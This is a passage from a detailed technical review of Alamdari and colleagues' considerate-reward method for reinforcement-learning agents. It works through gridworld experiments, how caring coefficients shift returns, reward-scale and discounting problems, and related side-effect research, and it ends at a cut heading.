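In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues report that, in general, as the caring coefficient increases, the acting agent's own return stays the same or falls, and the others' returns stay the same or rise. They observed this under the different versions of their reward. The trend can be derived from the reward rule in a few lines, without referring to keys or boxes.

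For any policy, let G be the acting agent's own return and H the others' expected return afterwards. With α1 = 1 and no discounting, the acting agent maximises G + α2 · H. Let policy A be the best one when α2 = a, and policy B the best one when α2 has a higher value b. Then:

- G(A) + a · H(A) ≥ G(B) + a · H(B), because A is best at a
- G(B) + b · H(B) ≥ G(A) + b · H(A), because B is best at b

Adding the two lines and cancelling the G terms gives (b − a) · (H(B) − H(A)) ≥ 0. Since b is larger than a, H(B) is at least as large as H(A), so raising the weight can't make the others do worse. The first line then gives G(A) − G(B) ≥ a · (H(B) − H(A)). The right side is at least 0 when a is not negative, so raising the weight can't make the acting agent do better.

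The proof requires that training finds the best policy, that the value function in the reward is the second agent's real one, and that H is the quantity we want to increase. The third condition limits what the trend shows under the other versions of the reward. With the worst-case version, the proof guarantees only that the lowest possible return doesn't fall. Suppose one ending gives two equally likely successors returns of −2 and −10, and another, which takes the acting agent one more step, gives them −9 and −9. Once α2 is above 1, the acting agent chooses the second ending because it raises the lowest return from −10 to −9, even though the successors' average return falls from −6 to −9.

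### Why the sum peaks at equal weights

When α1 and α2 are both 1, the acting agent maximises G + H, the sum of the two agents' returns, so its best policy reaches the highest total possible. Some other weights may give the same total. In the simultaneous version, every weight above 1/90 gives −58.

The same inequalities imply that the sum can't fall as the weight rises to 1 and can't rise as the weight increases further. When the weight goes from a to b, the second inequality means that the sum changes by at least (1 − b) · (H(B) − H(A)), which is never negative when b is 1 or less. By the first inequality, the sum changes by at most (1 − a) · (H(B) − H(A)), which is never positive when a is 1 or more.

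A weight of 1 is always among the best values, so a designer who wants the highest total does not need a sweep to find the weight. The preprint describes the peak only as occurring at "a middle value" of the weight.

This result does not hold with discounting. If the acting agent takes 25 steps and γ = 0.99, discounting multiplies the second agent's return by 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, so a nominal weight of 1 works like a weight of 0.78. The factor shrinks with every further step the acting agent takes. The experiments avoid the problem by using γ = 1.

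Equal weights are also meaningful only if the two rewards are on the same scale. In Craft-World they are, since both agents lose 1 per step. If the second agent had instead lost 10 per step, it would have behaved the same way. But in the simultaneous version, 8 steps of waiting by the acting agent would then raise the second agent's reward by 80, and the acting agent would start to wait at α2 = 0.1. With equal weights, the acting agent would have to wait to achieve the highest sum, purely because of the units. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach. They suggest that a designer might correct for different scales through the caring coefficients, but add that the right values may be hard to find.

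In their 2024 note, Alamdari and colleagues want an agent to pursue its own goals in a way that contributes to the social welfare of the collective. If social welfare means the sum of everybody's returns on a common scale, the caring coefficients have only one correct setting, and a weight of 7 is a mistake. A different weight makes sense if the designer wants to correct for units or thinks that some people's interests should count for more. The sweep can't be used to make that choice, because its measure of success is the plain sum of returns.

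### What was certain before training, and what the map decided

| Feature of the plotted curve | What decides it |
|---|---|
| The second agent's return never falls as α2 rises | The reward rule, on any map |
| The acting agent's return never rises | The reward rule, on any map |
| No weight gives a higher average than α2 = 1 | The reward rule, given γ = 1 and a correct value function |
| The lines are flat with sudden jumps | Whole-number rewards and a deterministic grid, so returns change only by whole numbers |
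| A huge gain for the second agent just above 0 | There is only one key, no box without it, and a storage place near the way out |
| The average falls at high weights | The map and the penalty of 12, which together make some favours cost more than they save |
| The exact weights and sizes of the jumps | The distances on the map, the penalty of 12 and the value of an impossible box |

The results of the 700 training runs could have differed from the first three rows only if Q-learning had failed to find the best policy or the second agent's value function had been inaccurate. The curve is therefore good evidence that the learning worked in a grid of this size. As in the kitchen, counting steps would have given the same result.

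The other rows could easily have come out differently. With a second key in the toolshed, the acting agent could take the first one and do little harm, and the huge gain just above α2 = 0 would disappear. If the only place to leave the key were 20 steps out of the way, an agent with a small weight would keep it. If every available favour helped the other agent at least as much as it set back the acting agent, the average would stay at its highest level up to α2 = 7, so caring too much would not lower the total.

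## What changed when the agent weighed several people differently?

In the kitchen and in Craft-World, the acting agent had only one other agent to consider. In three further grids, several agents shared the space and no ending suited them all equally well. Alamdari and colleagues call these experiments qualitative. They drew the learned paths on the maps but reported no returns, so readers have to work out the size of each gain and loss from the paths.

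### A doll and six entrances

Six agents share a doll, and each has its own entrance. Each agent comes in alone, plays with the doll, leaves it somewhere for the next agent and goes out the way it came, with a reward of −1 per step. Agent 1, the acting agent, has no information about which agent comes next, so the experimenters gave each agent's value function the same probability.

| Reward | Where agent 1 leaves the doll |
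|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | Nowhere, because it takes the doll with it |
| Krakovna-style baseline | At its own entrance |
| Expected return | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | Where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
| Negative change | Where it found it |

The top two rows are easy to explain. Without an auxiliary reward, the agent gains nothing by putting the doll down. The baseline uses agent 1's own value function, which is highest when the doll lies right by agent 1's door. The agent has to leave by that door anyway, so carrying the doll there takes few or no extra steps.

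An invented corridor helps explain the other three. Its squares are numbered from left to right, the five possible successors enter at squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 13, and the doll starts on square 9. The example ignores agent 1's own steps for now. The last column shows what the negative-change rule counts for each successor, which is the distance to the doll or to square 9, whichever is longer.

| Doll left on square | Average distance | Longest distance | Average that the negative-change rule counts |
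|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 8 | 6.0 |

The expected-return rule favours square 3, the middle of the five entrances. Moving the doll one square to the right from there would bring it closer to two successors but further from three. The worst-case rule favours square 7, halfway between the two outermost entrances. The negative-change rule favours square 9, because it counts the loss to the successor at square 13 but not the gains to the other four.

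Alamdari and colleagues explain the last result in their own grid by saying that moving the doll harms agent 6. It does, but the cap in the negative-change rule is enough to explain the result. Because of the cap, no ending can give a higher auxiliary reward than leaving everything in place, so agent 1 would earn nothing extra by moving the doll even if agent 6 did not exist. An agent with this reward changes things for others only when doing so saves it steps.

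Alamdari and colleagues describe the same placements at α2 = 5 in the workshop paper and at α2 = 10 in the preprint and the conference paper, and they don't explain the change. The equal probabilities divide this weight among the agents, so each agent's share is smaller than α2. If the set contains the five other agents, a step saved for one of them is worth one of agent 1's own steps at α2 = 5 and two at α2 = 10.

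### Would the rules disagree on another map?

The three rules lead to three different spots in the doll grid, but this is little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. Alamdari and colleagues tested one layout, and a layout where all the rules led to the same spot would not have illustrated how they differ.

Whether the rules agree depends on the corridor's layout. If the entrances are evenly spaced at squares 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, the expected-return and worst-case rules both favour square 7, and if the doll also starts there, all three rules agree. If the original layout is kept but the outlying entrance moves from square 13 to square 25, the expected-return rule still favours square 3, however far the fifth successor has to walk. The worst-case rule moves the doll to square 13, so the four successors on the left walk between 9 and 12 squares so that the fifth walks no more than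 12.

Other rules fall between the expected-return and worst-case rules. In their 2024 note, Alamdari and colleagues suggest the generalized Gini function, a standard measure of social welfare that gives larger weights to people who are worse off. In the original corridor, if the successor furthest from the doll has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, the best place for the doll is square 4. If the furthest successor's weight is below 2, the best place is square 3, as under the expected-return rule. If it is above 4, the best place is square 7, as under the worst-case rule. Alamdari and colleagues have not tested this function in the grids.

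The experimenters also did not ask anyone whether they would want a shared doll near the majority, halfway, or where it was. The agents are programs, and the experimenters chose the rule before training started. As in the kitchen, each formula produces the behaviour its designers had in mind, so the results don't show which placement people would prefer.

### A garden, a fence and a third walker

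In the garden grid, three agents walk one at a time from the bottom left corner to an exit, again at −1 per step. The shortest path goes through a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 when someone walks through it. The acting agent can go around, and it can also build a fence, for which it loses 50. The 2024 note names the owner Alice and agent 3 Bob.

The acting agent and the third walker both have a weight of 1, and the experimenters varied only the owner's:

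- At α2 = 0, the acting agent walks through the garden.
- At α2 = 1, it goes around.
- At α2 = 10, it builds the fence, and the third walker has to take the longer path too.

The detour takes d extra steps. The table below shows what each agent loses compared with a world in which everybody takes the shortest path and nobody minds.

| What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Owner | Third walker |
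|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the garden | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Goes around | −d | −20 | 0 |
| Goes around and builds a fence | −d − 50 | 0 | −d |

The owner loses 40 in the top row because the third walker, who follows a fixed policy, also goes through the garden. Going around therefore spares the owner only half of the damage.

Going around is worth it when 20 · α2 is larger than d, so the break-even weight is d/20. Building the fence lowers the acting agent's reward by another 50, adds d steps for the third walker, and saves the owner 20, so its break-even weight is (50 + d)/20. With a detour of 10 steps, the acting agent would go around at weights above 0.5 and build the fence at weights above 3.

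The calculation makes some assumptions:

- The fence costs 50 in total and adds no steps to the walk around the garden.
- The third walker always takes the shortest open path.
- The detour is equally long for both walkers.
- The owner's own walk to the exit doesn't change.
- The acting agent does not come back.
- The owner loses 20 for each person who crosses, and the state records that the acting agent has crossed.

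The last assumption follows from the result. The agent went around at a weight of 1, so its reward must have counted the two crossings separately. If the owner lost only 20 however many people crossed, going around would achieve nothing, since the third walker would trample the flowers anyway. The result also means the detour is at most 20 steps long, so the break-even weight for the fence is between 2.5 and 3.5. A weight of 4 would therefore have produced the same fence as a weight of 10.

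The fence has value only if the owner's value function also includes what the third walker will do. For the kitchen, the experimenters needed to know only what the next cook could do, but for the garden they had to work out how one person's behaviour affects another and include that effect in the acting agent's reward.

### Who pays for the fence?

The fence leaves the third walker worse off even though it has the same weight as the acting agent, because it walks d extra steps and gets nothing in return. A weight of 1 means only that the acting agent counts each of the walker's steps as one of its own. When the owner's weight is 10, the 20 points the owner saves count as 200, far more than the 50 for the fence plus the d for the detour.

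If everybody had equal weight, the fence would be a bad idea because it lowers the unweighted sum of returns by 30 + d. The fence resembles the extra wood in Craft-World, but there the acting agent bore the whole loss from its generosity. Here, part of the loss falls on someone who had no say in the decision.

A designer could protect the walker by raising its weight, α3. The owner's break-even weight for the fence is (50 + α3 · d)/20, where d is the length of the detour in steps. With a detour of 10 steps and the owner's weight at 10, the agent stops building once α3 is above 15, so the walker would need a higher weight than the owner to keep a path it was already using.

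The fence looks excessive partly because so few people walk past. If n walkers come after the acting agent, and each would upset the owner by 20, the break-even weight is (50 + n · d)/(20 · n). With a detour of 10 steps:

| Walkers who come later | Break-even weight for the fence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.55 |

With ten walkers, the fence would lower the walkers' combined reward by 150 and raise the owner's by 200, so an agent that weighs everybody equally would build it, even though each walker would be worse off. Building the fence looks like favouritism with the experiment's single walker, but it would look like sensible planning on a busier path under the same reward rule.

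Under the negative-change rule, by contrast, the acting agent would not build the fence at any weight. Before the agent moves, the owner can already expect to lose 20 to the third walker. Preventing that loss would improve on the initial state, and the agent gets no reward for improvements. It would still go around the garden, because crossing it would make the owner worse off than before. The rule protects the walker here, but it lets the walker trample the owner's flowers once.

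Alamdari and colleagues did not test the preprint's fairness reward, which counts only the lowest αi · Ei(s′). When returns are negative, as in all these grids, a higher weight lowers a person's product, so that person is more likely to count as the worst off. Positive returns reverse this effect. If each agent earned 100 for reaching the exit, a weight of 10 would make the owner look like the best-off person in the grid, and the acting agent would disregard the garden.

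### Harm to third parties on many maps

The garden is one hand-drawn map, so it can't show how common this kind of harm is. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. An assistant learns to help one user while a bystander walks to its own goals in the same grid. The assistant's reward leaves out the bystander, as it does the garden's owner at α2 = 0.

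The bystander's empowerment is how much its actions influence which states come later, measured here three steps ahead. A layout counted as a case of disempowerment if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how its reward was defined. Both extremes come from the condition in which the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 27 per cent when the assistant's reward was the user's empowerment, and 96 per cent when the assistant inferred the user's goal and acted on that.

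The range shows that harm to a third party occurs easily even on maps not designed to cause it, and that the choice of reward can matter more than the layout. But even a tiny drop counts as harm, so the percentages measure how often harm occurs, not how bad it is. They also describe a person with a weight of zero, whereas the garden's third walker has a weight of 1.

In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the assistant a reward that adds the empowerment of the user and the bystander with equal weights. They tested it on 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant trained for the user alone had disempowered the bystander. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the others, while the user's reward fell significantly. The 110 layouts were probably not typical, because the same user-only reward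 disempowered the bystander at a rate of only 27 to 56 per cent across the 400 layouts.

Yang and colleagues write that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". The same is true of the garden. The experimenters picked weights of 0, 1 and 10 to get three different paths, and nothing in the grid determines which weight is right for somebody's flowers.

### Could the people vote instead?

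One way to avoid choosing weights is to let people rank the possible behaviours. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) propose this in *Policy Aggregation* for people who share an environment but have different rewards, because a ranking, unlike a sum of rewards, doesn't depend on the scale of each person's rewards.

For a given policy, their methods measure the share of all possible policies, including random mixtures, that each person considers worse. A rough version for the three garden paths is a Borda count, with the acting agent, the owner and the third walker as voters. Each voter gives 2 points to its favourite path, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and splits the points between tied paths.

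| Voter | Through the garden | Around | Around, with a fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Owner | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Third walker | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The fence comes last, and would even if the owner lost 2,000 instead of 20 at each crossing. The vote needs no caring coefficient because it ignores how much each person minds. A trampled garden harms only the owner among the three voters, and the owner's strong objection counts for no more than the acting agent's mild wish to save a few steps.

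A veto rule breaks the tie. Under the proportional veto core, a standard of fairness the paper describes, any x per cent of the people should be able to veto x per cent of the alternatives. Applied loosely to this case, each of the three voters can rule out one path. The acting agent and the third walker rule out the fence, and the owner rules out the garden, so the detour remains. The acting agent also learned to take the detour at a weight of 1. This agreement is partly luck, because if the detour were longer than 20 steps, the weighted reward would send the agent through the garden, while the veto rule would still select the detour.

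### One key, five colleagues

The mail-room grid uses skills instead of values. The mail room is in the lower right corner, and its door needs a key. The acting agent fetches the key, collects a package and then has to leave the key in one of three places. One of five colleagues, A to E, will want a package next, with equal probability. The acting agent can go anywhere, but the colleagues can't all enter the same rooms.

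Each colleague's option is to collect a package, and it can start only if the colleague can reach the key. The auxiliary reward is α2 times the share of colleagues who can reach the key.

| Where the key is | Who can get it | Share | Auxiliary reward at α2 = 1 | At α2 = 5 | At α2 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | C and D | 40% | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Room 2 | A, B, C and D | 80% | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |
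| Common Area | Everybody | 100% | 1 | 5 | 25 |

At α2 = 1, the agent left the key in Room 1, the nearest place. At α2 = 5, it left the key in Room 2, and at α2 = 25, in the Common Area.

Alamdari and colleagues write that in the last case the agent "incurs some personal hardship". The choices limit how much hardship that can be:

- At α2 = 5, Room 2 is worth 2 more than Room 1, so it is at most 2 steps further away. It must be at least 1 step further, or the agent would have used it at α2 = 1.
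- Also at α2 = 5, the Common Area is worth 1 more than Room 2, and the agent did not go there, so it must be at least 1 step further than Room 2.
- At α2 = 25, the Common Area is worth 5 more than Room 2, and the agent did go there, so it is at most 5 steps further.

The Common Area is therefore 2 to 7 steps further away than Room 1. With five equally likely colleagues, each one who gains access to the key is worth α2/5 steps, which is a fifth of a step at α2 = 1, one step at α2 = 5 and five steps at α2 = 25. Colleague E, who can enter neither room, is the last to benefit. A designer who wanted to include E without raising the weight for everybody could give E's option a larger weight, an extension the paper mentions.

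The colleagues never collect packages in this experiment. The researchers encoded the states from which each colleague could start, but defined no policies for them. The reward ignores how far the colleagues have to walk, so the acting agent treats C and D as equally well served wherever it leaves the key, even if the Common Area is far from where they work.

The variant that multiplies each usable option by a value V(s′) is supposed to fix this, but it fails if the values are negative. Suppose each colleague loses 1 per step and needs 10 steps to collect a package. A colleague who can get the key then adds −10/5 = −2 to the sum, and a colleague who can't adds 0. At α2 = 1, the auxiliary reward is −4 for Room 1, −8 for Room 2 and −10 for the Common Area, so the acting agent does best by locking out as many people as it can. If each package is also worth 30 to the colleague who collects it,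 the values become positive and the rewards become 8, 16 and 20. Alamdari and colleagues give the formula without saying that the values must not be negative, and they did not run the variant in a grid.

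## How much did the results depend on goals, weights and settings chosen by hand?

The considerate reward needs the other agents' value functions with their probabilities, the caring coefficients, and the settings of the learning algorithm. The experimenters supplied all of these in the gridworld experiments, and the value functions matched the agents who came next. The results depend more on that match than on anything the acting agent learned.

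### Who supplied the value functions?

In the workshop paper's appendix, Alamdari and colleagues list how long they trained the other agents before the acting agent started. The preprint adds the simultaneous version of Craft-World.

| Grid | Source of the others' values or skills | Training steps for the others | What the acting agent's reward assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Q-learning | 800,000, including the agent without auxiliary reward | One known next cook in each scenario |
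| Crafting, one after the other | Q-learning | 400,000 | One known second agent |
| Crafting, both at once | Rules and rewards written by hand | None | One known second agent |
| Doll | Q-learning | 1,000,000 | Several possible successors, equally likely |
| Garden | Q-learning | 300,000 | Two known successors |
| Mail room | Initiation sets coded by hand | None | Five possible colleagues, equally likely |

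Alamdari and colleagues say they kept the sets this simple "to aid exposition". Only the doll and mail-room grids contain uncertainty about who comes next, and in both the set always includes the true successor.

When the other agents are trained in advance, their training has to include the states the acting agent might leave for them. Q-learning corrects an entry in its table only when the agent visits that state, so the next cook's values for a contaminated kitchen are right only if the cook trained in one. If the table starts at zero, a common choice, every state the cook never visited keeps a value of 0. When each step loses 1, 0 is higher than every correct value, so the acting agent would earn the most by leaving the kitchen in a condition the next cook had never trained in. Nothing in the reported behaviour suggests that this happened, so the training presumably covered the states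 that mattered.

A value function can also only reflect what the state records. If the kitchen's state did not include contamination, the allergic cook's value would be the same before and after the peanuts, so the designer still has to think of contamination. With the considerate reward, the designer does not have to decide how bad each kind of damage is, because one entry for "a cook who wants to make this meal" covers spoiled food, missing salt and a dirty counter.

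### A next cook who may be allergic

In the Peanut scenario, the acting agent disinfected the kitchen because its reward used the allergic cook's value function with probability 1. Suppose instead that the next cook is allergic with probability p. Disinfecting takes one more step than cleaning, and a cook who cannot make the meal loses L more than one who can.

Under the expected-return rule, the next cook loses p · L on average if the acting agent only cleans, and disinfecting removes that loss. The acting agent therefore disinfects when α2 · p · L is greater than 1. At α2 = 1, p must be above 1 per cent if L = 100 and above 10 per cent if L = 10.

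Under the worst-case rule, the size of p doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. The allergic cook then has the lowest value, so the acting agent disinfects when α2 · L is larger than 1. At α2 = 1, this is true for both values of L.

| Probability of an allergy in the set | Expected return, L = 100 | Expected return, L = 10 | Worst case, L = 100 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic cook not in the set | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
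| 0.5% | Cleans | Cleans | Disinfects |
| 5% | Disinfects | Cleans | Disinfects |
| 50% | Disinfects | Disinfects | Disinfects |

If the set of value functions omits the allergic cook's, all the remaining ones assign the same value to a clean kitchen and a disinfected one. The auxiliary reward is then the same for both outcomes, whatever the value of α2, but disinfecting still takes an extra step. So even an agent with α2 = 1,000,000 would leave the kitchen clean but not disinfected, and the allergic cook could not eat.

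A higher weight can make up for a probability or loss that is set too low, because only the product α2 · p · L matters. If the designer estimates p at 0.5 per cent when it is really 5 per cent, setting α2 to 10 instead of 1 corrects the error exactly. But the agent then also gives ten times as much weight to every other effect it has on the others, so it may help them even when it loses more than they gain.

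A different error in the set can disable the worst-case rule, which otherwise looks like the safer choice here. Suppose a normal meal takes 9 steps, L is 100, and the set also contains a cook for whom any meal takes 150 steps. A cook who cannot make the meal then has a value of −109, while the slow cook's value is −150 whether the kitchen is contaminated, cleaned or disinfected. The lowest value is therefore always −150, so the agent does not even clean. Adding one badly off person whom the agent cannot help removes its reason to help anybody whose loss is smaller.

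Wrong initiation sets have the same effect in the mail room. If the experimenters had wrongly coded colleague E as able to enter Room 2, the agent's reward would have counted a key left there as available to all five colleagues, just as in the Common Area. Because Room 2 is closer, the agent would never have carried the key to the Common Area, and E would have had no key at any weight.

### When a wrong set turns help into harm

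The conference paper warns that an inaccurate distribution can make the agent fail to accommodate others or harm them. In the workshop paper, Alamdari and colleagues describe the harmful case as an agent causing more side effects "in a misguided effort to help others". They did not test this case, but the Cookies scenario, where the acting agent preheats the oven for the next cook, shows how it could arise.

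Suppose the hand-chosen set of next cooks contains only one who wants to bake cookies, while in reality 30 per cent of next cooks bake and the other 70 per cent have to spend a step turning the oven off. The acting agent spends one step preheating the oven. This saves the bakers 2 steps and adds 1 step for everyone else, so the next cook loses 0.1 steps on average, and both the acting agent and the next cook are worse off.

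With a correct set, the average gain for the next cook is 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, where q is the share of bakers. At α2 = 1, the agent would preheat only if q were above two thirds. If q were 30 per cent, the gain would be negative, and no positive weight would make the agent preheat.

### Where a realistic set could come from

Alamdari and colleagues have not tried to solve the problem of acquiring, representing or computing with a realistic distribution over other people's values, and they list this as a limitation in both the preprint and the workshop paper. In the preprint, they suggest that designers could learn the distribution by watching the environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing.

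Watching people cook can miss the allergic cook. If 3 per cent of the people in a building are allergic and the designer watches 50 of them, chosen at random, cook a meal, the chance of seeing no allergic cook is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. With L = 100, an agent with the right set would disinfect, but in roughly one building in five, an agent with the observed set would clean instead. The chance of missing allergic cooks rises if they avoid a kitchen that makes them ill, since the designer then sees only the people whom the kitchen already suits.

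The designer can add an allergic cook by hand with a small probability, but must first think of allergies. The considerate reward was meant to prevent unforeseen harm, but it does so only when someone has anticipated the needs of the people affected.

The preprint also proposes checking a trained policy by running it in simulation while varying the environment, much as engineers test software for safety-critical systems. Alamdari and colleagues add that this would not be foolproof. A simulation would catch the missing allergy only if somebody included an allergic cook in it. They report no such test on their own grids, where varying the next cook's needs would have been an easy place to start.

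### What a caring coefficient measures

If the experimenter multiplies all of agent i's rewards by a positive number c, agent i's best policy stays the same, because every policy's return changes by the same factor. Its value function becomes c · V. In the acting agent's reward, the term for agent i becomes

- αi · (c · V) = (c · αi) · V

Multiplying a person's rewards by c has the same effect on the acting agent as multiplying that person's weight by c. In the garden, the owner had a weight of 1 and the acting agent went around the flowers. If all of the owner's rewards had been ten times as large and the weight still 1, the agent would have built the fence, as it did at a weight of 10. Scaling the rewards would not have changed the owner's route to the exit.

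A caring coefficient has meaning only on a common scale, which sets how much one unit of reward for one person is worth in units for another. In most of the grids, everybody loses 1 per step, so a weight of 1 means that an agent counts another's step as much as its own. But the experimenters chose how many steps the other losses equal: 20 for a trampled garden, 50 for the fence and 100 for an unfinished box. A weight of 1 on the garden's owner is equal treatment only if trampling the garden really is as bad for the owner as 20 extra steps.

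The version with a single α2 is even more ambiguous, because its reward contains only the product of α2, the probability P(V) and the value V. A person whose rewards are ten times as large but who has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing affects the agent exactly as someone with ordinary rewards who is certain to appear. Nobody could tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether the designer thought a person unlikely to appear, unimportant or easily satisfied.

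Rules that look at the lowest value need even more agreement, since they also depend on where each person's scale starts. Suppose two people have these values after endings X and Y:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending X | −10 | −8 | −18 | −10 |
| Ending Y | −12 | −3 | −15 | −12 |
| Ending X, person 2 has 20 more steps to do anyway | −10 | −28 | −38 | −28 |
| Ending Y, person 2 has 20 more steps to do anyway | −12 | −23 | −35 | −23 |

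The sum favours Y by 3 in both versions. The lowest value favours X in the original version but Y once person 2 has a longer task, even though the acting agent cannot affect those 20 steps. Whether a designer finds this sensible depends on whether they think having a long task makes a person badly off.

Alamdari and colleagues call the scale problem a classic philosophical one that others have already raised in AI safety. Correcting for it through the caring coefficients only moves the decision from the rewards to the weights, as the garden example shows. The options rule replaces values with a yes or no, so no one's large values can dominate. This assumes that, apart from differences in probability, every option is worth the same to the person who wants it.

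*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), from another group, reports experiments on four tasks in SafeLife, a collection of more complicated grid environments. Its results also depended strongly on the size of the side-effect penalty in a baseline method and the weight on safety in the paper's own method, both set by hand. Policies with few side effects often achieved little on the task, in some cases because the agent did almost nothing. The researchers picked the settings they judged to give the best balance and used them on all four tasks. In the Toronto grids, the acting agent always finished its task, so choosing the weight never meant giving up task performance for fewer side effects.

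### One algorithm and one map per grid

The learning rate was 1 in every grid, so each new estimate replaced the old one completely. This works in a deterministic grid but would fail on a slippery floor. Suppose a step onto the wet patch leads with equal probability to a state worth −2 or one worth −10, and a dry route is worth −8. Including −1 for the step itself, the wet patch is worth −7 on average, so it is the better choice. With a learning rate of 1, its estimated value is always −3 or −11, depending on the last outcome. After one bad slip, the agent would switch to the dry route and return to the patch only through random exploration. A lower learning rate would average over several slips, but the experiments did not need one.

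The exploration settings varied between experiments. Alamdari and colleagues raised the probability of a random action from the usual 0.2 to 0.5 in the long Craft-World sweep. For the simultaneous version, they list a probability of 0 and 10 million training steps for each weight. An agent that never acts at random can still explore if its table of action values starts at zero, because untried actions then rank above any action whose estimated value has fallen below zero.

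Each experiment was repeated ten times, but the papers give a spread only for training times, such as 37.64 ± 0.06 seconds for the kitchen, and not for step counts or returns. This would be a serious gap in most reinforcement-learning papers, but it matters less here because ten runs that all find a best policy in a deterministic grid must have the same total reward. Any difference between them would come from ties like the one over the salt shelf. The papers do not report whether all ten runs ended in the same behaviour.

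Each experiment also used the same map for all its runs. Ten runs show that the learning algorithm is reliable on that map, but they give no information about other kitchens or gardens. Yang and colleagues came closer to what would be needed by testing 400 random layouts, though with a different reward.

The negative-change rule also requires choosing a reference state, against which changes are measured. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) found in gridworld experiments that a poor choice can give an agent an incentive to prevent irreversible changes, including those that other agents make. Its remedy includes comparing each state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses this kind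 of comparison, and averages only the negative changes that an action causes.

The choice of reference state would have mattered in Craft-World. Under a penalty of that kind, the acting agent would lose reward for picking up the only key, because nobody else could then reach it. The penalty gives nothing for improvements, so the agent would have no reason to spend a step putting the key back. If the penalty instead compared the final state with the initial state, once at the end, the agent would return the key. Alamdari and colleagues left other reference states to future work.

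### Why an agent might never finish

When the others' values are negative, the auxiliary reward penalizes finishing, and an agent that loses nothing by waiting may wait forever. Suppose a robot loses nothing per step, earns 10 for finishing, and weights the next person's value by α2 = 1. If that person can expect at best −15 after the robot finishes, then finishing is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot's best policy is to stand still.

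Alamdari and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that this cannot happen under the expected-return rule if γ = 1, the acting agent's own reward r1 is always negative, and at least one policy is certain to finish. Every optimal policy then finishes with probability 1. They note that the result resembles a theorem in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* by Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020).

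The proof uses the argument from the kitchen's impossible meals. A policy that might never finish has a value of −∞ in some state, so it is worse than one that is certain to finish. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the loss per step cannot shrink towards zero, so the total loss is infinite.

This argument assumes nothing about the auxiliary reward except that it is finite, so it also works for the worst-case and negative-change rules in the doll grid and for the separate weights in the garden. In the mail room the auxiliary reward is never negative, so finishing brings no penalty.

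The proof also needs α1 to be above zero, which the proposition does not state. If α1 = 0, the agent's own steps no longer count, and its total reward is 0 if it never finishes and negative if it does. The formula allows such a completely selfless agent, which would therefore never leave the kitchen. In all the experiments, α1 was 1, each step had a reward of −1 and γ was 1, so the conditions held.

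With discounting they fail. An agent that loses 1 per step forever then has a total return of −1/(1 − γ), which is finite. Let F be the others' expected return after the best reachable ending. If the agent finishes after n steps, its total is

- −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · α2 · F

Subtracting the value of never finishing leaves γⁿ · (1/(1 − γ) + α2 · F). Finishing is better only when α2 · |F| is smaller than 1/(1 − γ), however short the task is. If the others can expect −25 at best:

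| γ | Total if the agent never finishes | Agent never finishes when α2 is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −50 | 2 |
| 0.99 | −100 | 4 |
| 0.999 | −1,000 | 40 |
| 1 | −∞ | No such weight |

The Craft-World experiment tested values of α2, the weight on concern for others, up to 7. With γ = 0.99 and a second agent whose expected return was −25 at best, the acting agent would never have left the grid at the higher values of α2, so more concern for others would have made it less useful to them.

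The problem comes from expressing the others' interests as losses. In Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward, a task gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, so the auxiliary reward is never a penalty. A designer could get the same effect here by adding a large constant to F. Without discounting (γ = 1), this does not change which ending is best. With discounting, the constant shrinks with every step, which gives the agent a reason to hurry and skip favours.

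All the published grids have no discounting, deterministic outcomes and negative step rewards, and their surroundings don't change by themselves while the acting agent completes its task. The simultaneous version comes closest to having changing surroundings because the second agent also moves, but that agent follows rules the experimenters fixed in advance.

### Reruns by others

A brief search found no independent rerun of these experiments, on the original maps or new ones, though it was too narrow to rule one out. The group's 2024 note summarizes the earlier results and adds no experiments.

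Alamdari and colleagues published their code, which should contain numbers that the papers leave out, such as the value of an impossible meal. Rerunning the experiments would be quick, since the Craft-World sweep took about 2.6 hours on one workstation and the others took less than two minutes each. Only small changes to the setup would be needed to test random maps, a discount factor below 1, or a next cook whose needs differ from those in the value-function set.

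## How did agents that did not know the other agent's goal behave in door, sharing and box-moving tasks?

The considerate reward protects only the people whose value functions the designer supplies. Other research groups tried to avoid this requirement by giving the learning agent a proxy for the other agent's return, such as how well the learning agent itself would do in the other's position, how many squares the other can reach, or how much the other's actions matter. The designer then doesn't need to know the other agent's goal, but the proxy has to rise and fall with that agent's return. Researchers can check in small grids when it does.

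### Swapping places with a cat

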